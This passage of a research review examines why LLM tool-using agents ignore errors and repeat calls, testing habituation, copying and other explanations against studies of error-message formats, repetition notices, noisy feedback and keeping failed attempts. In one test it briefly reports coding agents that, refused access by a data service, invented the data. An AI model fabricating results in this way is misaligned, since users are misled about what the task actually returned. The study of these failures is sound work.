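The fading also has a different effect from recovery in habituation. In *DeLoop*, the record of an action discourages the agent from running it again, so the agent falls back into repetition as the record loses influence with distance. Fading would make an agent more responsive to new warnings only if the old ones had been suppressing its response, as in habituation, and no study described here has measured such suppression for errors or warnings.

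The harness can also remove old text by compacting the history or dropping its oldest part. If a model's weakened response returned after that, the recovery would resemble what happens in some nickel oxide devices that Smart and colleagues discuss. Pulses of hydrogen gradually weaken the devices' response, which stays weak after the pulses stop, until a pulse of ozone restores it. Smart and colleagues distinguish this from spontaneous recovery, in which withholding the stimulus is enough to restore the response.

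Some newer models combine attention with recurrent layers, which carry forward a running summary of the text and gradually lose older information. This fading memory, which a plain transformer lacks, could in principle let such a model recover during a pause without any change to its context. A researcher could test this by giving both kinds of model the same series of warnings followed by the same quiet steps, then comparing how they respond to the next warning.

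## What the success and failure of remedies show about the cause

Developers have tried many ways of getting stuck agents to respond to errors, and each remedy also tests an explanation of why agents ignore them. If agents habituate, making the error look new should restore the response. If they copy their earlier calls, hiding the failed call should help. If an agent has wrongly judged an error harmless, better information should help, and if the error has got lost in a long context, moving it to the end should help.

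Most remedies change several of these things at once, so success alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Agents also often recover without help. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that used computers and websites. The agents resolved 725 of them on their own, often within a few steps. A change of course after a reminder is therefore weak evidence that the reminder helped, unless similar runs without it went worse.

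### The same error, delivered differently

Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They stopped a conversation just after a tool call failed, kept the error text the same and changed how the model received it. Some versions added a note that restated the failed call, its arguments and the error. Most of these also added one sentence of guidance suited to the kind of error, for example, that retrying the same call should succeed.

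| Condition | Failed call and its error | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Kept | None |
| C1 | Kept | Guidance at the end of the tool's message |
| C2 | Removed | Note and guidance at the end of the user's last message, or in a new one if the last message isn't the user's |
| C3 | Kept | Note and guidance in a new user message after the failure |
| C4 | Removed | Note and guidance in a new user message |

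In unmodified conversations (C0), five of the first study's six original models retried after at most 37% of temporary errors, so they persisted too little, unlike a model in a retry loop. Qwen3-8B never retried after these errors, and it corrected only 2% of the calls whose error message included the fix. It did stop after every error it could not fix, but it seems to have given up after almost any error. Llama-3.1-8B did the opposite, calling the tool again in about 98% of cases, whatever the error. Each model had seen only one error, so repetition can't have caused either behavior.

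The researchers then removed the failed exchange and put the note, without guidance, in the user's message. The five reluctant models now retried after 95% to 100% of temporary errors. Habituation can't explain this, since there was no repeated error to recover from. Copying doesn't explain it well either, because it predicts fewer repeats once the failed call is gone, although the note still named the tool and its arguments.

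The gain may come partly from returning the model to a request it has apparently not acted on yet, so that it makes the obvious call. That would also explain why, as a side effect, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B now stopped after only 30% and 60% of the errors they could not fix, down from 100%. But the five models did use the note, because they corrected 87% to 100% of the fixable calls.

Adding guidance (C2) brought stopping back to 100% in every model in the first study except Llama-3.1-8B, which never stopped. The same problem appeared in a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, in the second study. After errors it could not fix, that model stopped in 95% of cases with the original conversation, 2% with C2 and 100% with C3. Removing the failed exchange had made the model stop far less often than it did without any remedy.

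### A response that grew with repetition

In a follow-up, Woo and colleagues tested ways to make Llama-3.1-8B stop calling tools. Stronger wording had no effect, and even the instruction "Do not call any tool again" stopped it in 0 of 60 cases. Adding a new user message after the failed exchange stopped it in 59 of 60.

More failures also worked. With two failed exchanges in its history, the model stopped in 41 of 60 cases, and with three it stopped in 58. With one failed exchange, in the main experiment, it had stopped in about 2%. As response rates, these are roughly

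$$R(1) = 0.02, \qquad R(2) = 0.68, \qquad R(3) = 0.97.$$

Of the agent experiments described so far, this one comes closest to measuring $R(k)$, and the rate rises with the number of failures. The researchers set that number themselves, so selection can't explain the rise. A good reasoner facing a real, recurring failure should show a similar pattern, except that it would have stopped at the first error. If the model were copying its earlier calls, the rate should have fallen, because each failed exchange gave it another call to copy.

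The result is weaker evidence against habituation because this model barely responded to the first error, so its response had little room to decline, and three errors is a short series. The result also comes from only one 8-billion-parameter model, tested in artificial scenarios.

Woo and colleagues also calculated Gumaan's corrective gain on their own test cases, for the models where they could. The gain was positive, at 0.45 nats per token in the smaller models and 0.52 in the larger ones, so a recorded failure usually made the failed call less likely. It made the call more likely in about 12% of cases, compared with at least 90% in Gumaan's much smaller models.

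Size may not fully explain the difference. A sensible call can fail because a server is briefly down, and in Gumaan's games too, a recorded failure made favoured moves less likely.

Comparing C3 with C4 tests copying more directly, because both add the same note but only C4 hides the failed call. Hiding the call lowered the share of correct actions by an average of 3.8 points in the smaller models and 1.9 in the larger ones. Copying the failed call unchanged would have been a mistake in two of the three kinds of error, so models with a strong tendency to copy should have done better in C4. The test isn't clean, because the note repeats the call's contents in both conditions.

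### More retries on one benchmark, no effect on another

Woo and colleagues built C3 into the software that runs the model and tested it on whole tasks. On ToolMaze, a benchmark that makes tools fail on purpose, C3 raised the success rate on visible errors by 14.2 points in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points in models with 32 to 70 billion.

In the smaller models, nearly all of the gain came from temporary faults, where success rose from 2.7% to 28.3%. On permanent faults, it rose only from 48.3% to 51.0%. ToolMaze counts a run with a temporary fault as a success only if the model calls the failed tool at least twice. The remedy therefore worked largely by getting agents to repeat a call, and anyone who measured habituation by counting repeats would have concluded that the remedy made the agents more habituated.

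On the tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the same remedy changed the results by −1.1 and +0.5 points, neither distinguishable from zero. The software gave no guidance on one of the three visible faults, a missing tool, because it treated that error as ambiguous. The score also depends on the final state of a long task, so one better decision may not change it.

Accurate information helped more than a new message. In another ToolMaze condition, the harness was given the exact fault the researchers had inserted, and it added the right guidance to the tool's own message. This condition outperformed C3 by 16.8 points in the smaller models and 18.5 in the larger ones, even though guidance in a tool message had worked less well in the earlier studies. The C3 software inferred the type of fault from the error text, and it gave correct guidance on only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors.

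In a small test closer to the loops that users complain about, a data service refused every request from a coding agent because the agent had no access token. Without the remedy, Qwen3-8B made an average of 7.7 requests per run and Qwen3-32B made 3.8, and in some runs they invented the data. With the remedy, both models made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. The test had only six tasks. The guidance also told the agent outright that retrying would not help, so the result again shows the value of the information at least as much as the value of how it was delivered.

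### Novelty, authority or position

A new user message could work because it is new, because it comes from someone with authority, or because it is the last thing the model reads. C3 changes all of these at once and also repeats the error.

Position at the end of the context can't be the main reason in the simple scenarios. The tool's error message already came last in C0, and the guidance was the last sentence in C1. Even so, Qwen3-8B retried after only 8% of temporary errors in C1, and Gemma 4 12B after 23%. The contexts were also no longer than 4,096 tokens, so the models are very unlikely to have missed the error because of context length.

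Llama-3.1-8B ignored the same note whether it came from the user or in a system message, so authority alone was not enough to make it stop. In C4, the note also comes in a new user message, and the model never stopped. It stopped only when the new message came after a failed exchange that was still in its history, so stopping depended on the order of the conversation.

For other models, the role attached to a message may matter more. Nghi Bui, describing the coding agent OpenDev in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), reports that reminders worked noticeably better as user messages than as system messages, but gives no figures. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment that moved a wrong statement, word for word, from the model's own thoughts into a message from a user, a tool or the system. The models then pointed out the error 23 to 93 percentage points more often,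 which suggests that they treat text differently depending on where it seems to come from.

Novelty is harder to rule out, because the note was new every time. The software adds each note to a single request and leaves it out of later ones, so notes never accumulate in the history. A researcher could test novelty by letting five or ten notes accumulate and checking whether the last one still works, as it should if the effect comes from the type of message.

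Bui believes that a reminder shown on every step becomes noise that the model learns to ignore, so OpenDev shows each kind of reminder between one and three times. This is the clearest claim of habituation from a developer, but the report doesn't measure any decline in response. Bui also reports that before these limits were in place, some reminders appeared on every step and the agent got stuck responding to them, which is the opposite of habituation.

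### Notices that point out the repetition

Another remedy is to tell the agent that it is repeating itself. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, tested ToolPulse, a program that monitors an agent and adds short notices to the tools' output. They ran three models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3-Coder-Plus and Qwen3.6-27B, on 90 bug-fixing tasks. Each model did each task once without notices and once with each of four kinds of notice, for a total of 1,350 runs.

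One notice appeared when the agent made the same call with the same arguments three times in a row. Another appeared when the same tool returned the same error again within eight steps and the agent had changed nothing in between, a pattern the researchers call failure inertia.

A language model judged 110 of the failure-inertia notices to be justified, and in 100 of those cases the agent then made a real attempt to deal with the error. Agents responded less often to notices about identical calls. They switched to a different action immediately after 80 of 164 notices, but in 60 of those 80 cases they made another run of identical calls later in the task.

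These figures have no matching baseline, because the researchers didn't score what agents did at the same points without a notice. In their pilot study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same call twice in a row on three occasions without notices, and each time it moved on by itself. With notices, it moved on after 58% to 89% of such repeats, depending on the version. Three cases are too few to show that the notices did harm, but they suggest that 100 out of 110 might not be far above what the agents would have done anyway.

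Yang and colleagues don't report whether later notices worked as well as the first. The relapses don't show whether they did, because an agent can respond fully to every notice and still fall into a new loop. The 164 notices about identical calls came from only 34 runs, so some agents received many. An agent that ignores a notice automatically gets more, so a falling response rate in these runs could come from selection rather than habituation.

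The best available comparison concerns a third problem, in which the agent's recent steps are all very similar. When a second language model wrote the advice, 144 runs received 1,124 notices, mostly on consecutive steps, with up to 30 in a row. When the advice was a fixed text, 140 runs received 236 notices, never on consecutive steps. Agents responded properly to 60.0% of the justified notices in the first group and 59.3% in the second. If notices quickly lost their effect, agents in the first group should have responded properly less often.

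That is weak evidence against habituation because the second model wrote each notice afresh, and the varied wording could have kept the agents responsive. The detector also looks back over several stretches of work, so it may have issued another notice after the agent had already begun to change.

ToolPulse also tried placing the same reminder beside the tool's output in a structured data object. Across all the problems ToolPulse detects, agents responded properly to 52.6% of the structured reminders and 67.8% of the plain ones. The structured version did better for failure inertia (26 of 27, compared with 20 of 23) and worse for identical calls (4 of 68, compared with 4 of 16). An unusual format doesn't guarantee attention. But the format stayed the same throughout each run, and habituation predicts a recovery only when the cue changes after the agent has stopped responding to the old one.

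Breaking up the repetition did little to help agents complete their tasks. They fixed the bug in 101 of 270 runs without notices and in 99 to 105 with them, depending on the kind of notice. Gumaan's ban on repeated calls had the same outcome in a far smaller model. In both cases, the agents seem to have looped mostly because they didn't know how to solve the problem.

Duan and colleagues found that recovering from one error can help an agent recover from a later error of the same type. Habituation would make the later recovery less likely, although runs with an early recovery may simply have had more capable agents or easier tasks.

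### Fewer loops with less accurate observations

The remedy that looks most like dishabituation comes from *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026), which gave models a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts. Whether a part can move depends on the positions of the others, and the model has to work out these dependencies by trying moves. In a simulated version, GPT-4o received a written description of the positions and had 20 moves to free the target part.

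The researchers then made some of the feedback false by telling the model, with a set probability, that its last move had the opposite result from the real one. The model solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials with accurate feedback. Its success rate peaked at roughly two thirds of trials, about 2.85 times as high, when 40% of the feedback was false, and fell when more of it was false.

Loops followed the reverse pattern. Zenkri and Brock counted a loop whenever a sequence of at least three moves appeared twice in a trial. About 80% of trials contained a loop when the feedback was accurate, and the figure was about 26% lower at the 40% noise level. Trials with loops were more common where success was lower (correlation −0.69).

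Habituation could explain this, because when a part won't move, the model reads the same description again and again, and a false report interrupts the repetition. Copying could also explain it, because a more varied history gives the model less of a pattern to continue. A simpler possibility is that false reports pushed the model into trying other parts more or less at random, which is a decent strategy in a puzzle with four parts. At the best noise level, the reports were right only 60% of the time, so the model can't have been learning much from them.

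One could separate these explanations by changing something irrelevant in each description, such as the wording or the order of the parts, while keeping the results accurate. If novelty broke the loops, that change alone should break them. Zenkri and Brock call the reduction in loops only a candidate explanation. Each noise level had just 30 trials, and GPT-4o is an old model.

Reasonable inference fares worst here, since a model that used its feedback well would not do better when 40% of it was false.

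### Whether to keep or clear a failed attempt

Developers disagree about what should happen to a failed attempt before the next one. Yang argues for clearing it, on the basis of a mathematical model of retries. Let $p_0$ be the chance that a first attempt succeeds, and $p_1$ the chance for a later attempt with a failure still in the context. The chance of success within $K$ attempts is then

$$P_K = p_0 + (1-p_0)\left[1-(1-p_1)^{K-1}\right].$$

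Clearing the context gives every attempt the same chance of success, $p_0$, so the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is $P_K = 1-(1-p_0)^K$. Yang proves that clearing the context is always better, but the proof assumes that $p_1$ is lower than $p_0$, which is the point in dispute.

The evidence for that assumption comes from the coding agent that solved 76.1% of problems on its first attempt and 81.2% within three. Putting those figures into the formula gives $p_1 = 0.113$. Yang reports that the model fits the data almost perfectly, but a model with one free parameter can always match one remaining data point.

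A model with no contamination fits just as well. Suppose the agent always solves 69.3% of the problems, solves another 13.6% half the time, and never solves the remaining 17.1%. Its success rate on the first attempt is

$$0.693 + 0.136 \times 0.5 = 0.761,$$

and within three attempts it is

$$0.693 + 0.136 \times (1 - 0.5^3) = 0.812.$$

Both match, although earlier failures have no effect on later attempts.

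Others keep failures visible. Woo and colleagues cite Yichao Ji of Manus, an AI agent company, who argues that a model needs to see its failed actions to stop repeating them. Keeping the history unchanged also lets the software reuse earlier computation. Anthropic offers a feature that clears old tool results, but it is meant to save space in the context.

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, tested directly whether a record of a failed attempt affects the next one. They took 181 failed attempts by GPT-5.4-mini to fix real bugs in Python programs, restored the original files and let the model try again. It fixed 54 with no record of the failure and 71 when it could read a shortened transcript of the failed attempt. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but it is in the opposite direction from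 what contamination predicts.

The results also show that the problems differed in difficulty, as the alternative to Yang's model requires. The tested model fixed 17 of the 181 problems under all five of the study's conditions and did not fix 63 under any of them.

In a follow-up, giving the model only a notice that an earlier attempt had failed made no significant difference. GPT-5.4-mini fixed 12.2 percentage points more of the bugs with the transcript than with the notice, while the larger GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference between the two. The smaller model seems to have needed the details in the transcript rather than just the signal of failure.

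This is compatible with Gumaan's finding that very small models copy a failed call, because Ye and colleagues used random sampling and presented the transcript in the prompt as a record of someone's earlier attempt, not as the model's own recent actions. With greedy decoding, clearing a single failed call made Gumaan's model repeat it far more often. What to clear therefore depends on the model, the decoding method, and whether the failure was one call or a whole attempt.

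A record also helps only if the agent draws the right lesson from it. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) had agents retry visual puzzles after writing a structured account of their failure, including what they would do next. In all 24 accounts, the agents blamed how they had carried out the moves or what they had been able to see. In 15, they said they would continue with the failed plan or test it again, and they never proposed a different one. An agent that follows such an account will repeat its mistake even though it has paid close attention to the failure.

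Restoring lost information has had little effect so far. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Renor (2026) tested a coding agent whose harness cut old findings when the context filled up. Putting the latest finding back made no measurable difference to Gemma 4 31B, which solved 47 of 98 tasks with the finding restored and 48 without it. The number of repeated actions didn't clearly change either, but the estimate was imprecise, and the harness had something to restore at only 47% to 65% of the points where it cut the history.

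### What each result does to each explanation

The remedy that would best test habituation is to change only a cue's appearance after repetition has weakened the agent's response to it. None of these studies tried this. The existing results bear on the four explanations as follows.

| Result | Habituation | Copying | Reasonable inference | Loss in a long context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a first error into a user message changed what most models did | Can't explain it, since nothing had repeated | Can't explain the extra retries | Counts against it, since the information was the same | Can't explain it, since the context was short and the error came last |
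| Llama-3.1-8B stopped more often after two or three failures than after one | Counts against it, though there was little response to lose | Counts strongly against it in this model | Fits | No bearing |
| Hiding the failed call made little difference when a note restated it | No bearing | Counts against it, but the note repeated the call's contents | Fits | No bearing |
| Exact guidance about the fault beat a new message | Little bearing | Little bearing | Fits | Little bearing |
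| Agents responded to notices about repetition but often relapsed | Undecided without a count by notice | Fits, since the repeated calls stayed in the context | Fits if the notice told the agent something new | Fits if the agent had lost track of its calls |
| False feedback went with fewer loops | Fits | Fits | Counts against it | No bearing |
| A transcript of the failure did no worse than a clean retry, and a bare notice had no clear effect | Little bearing | Counts against it for whole attempts | Fits | Little bearing |
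| Restoring a lost finding changed nothing measurable | No bearing | No bearing | Little bearing | Counts weakly against it |
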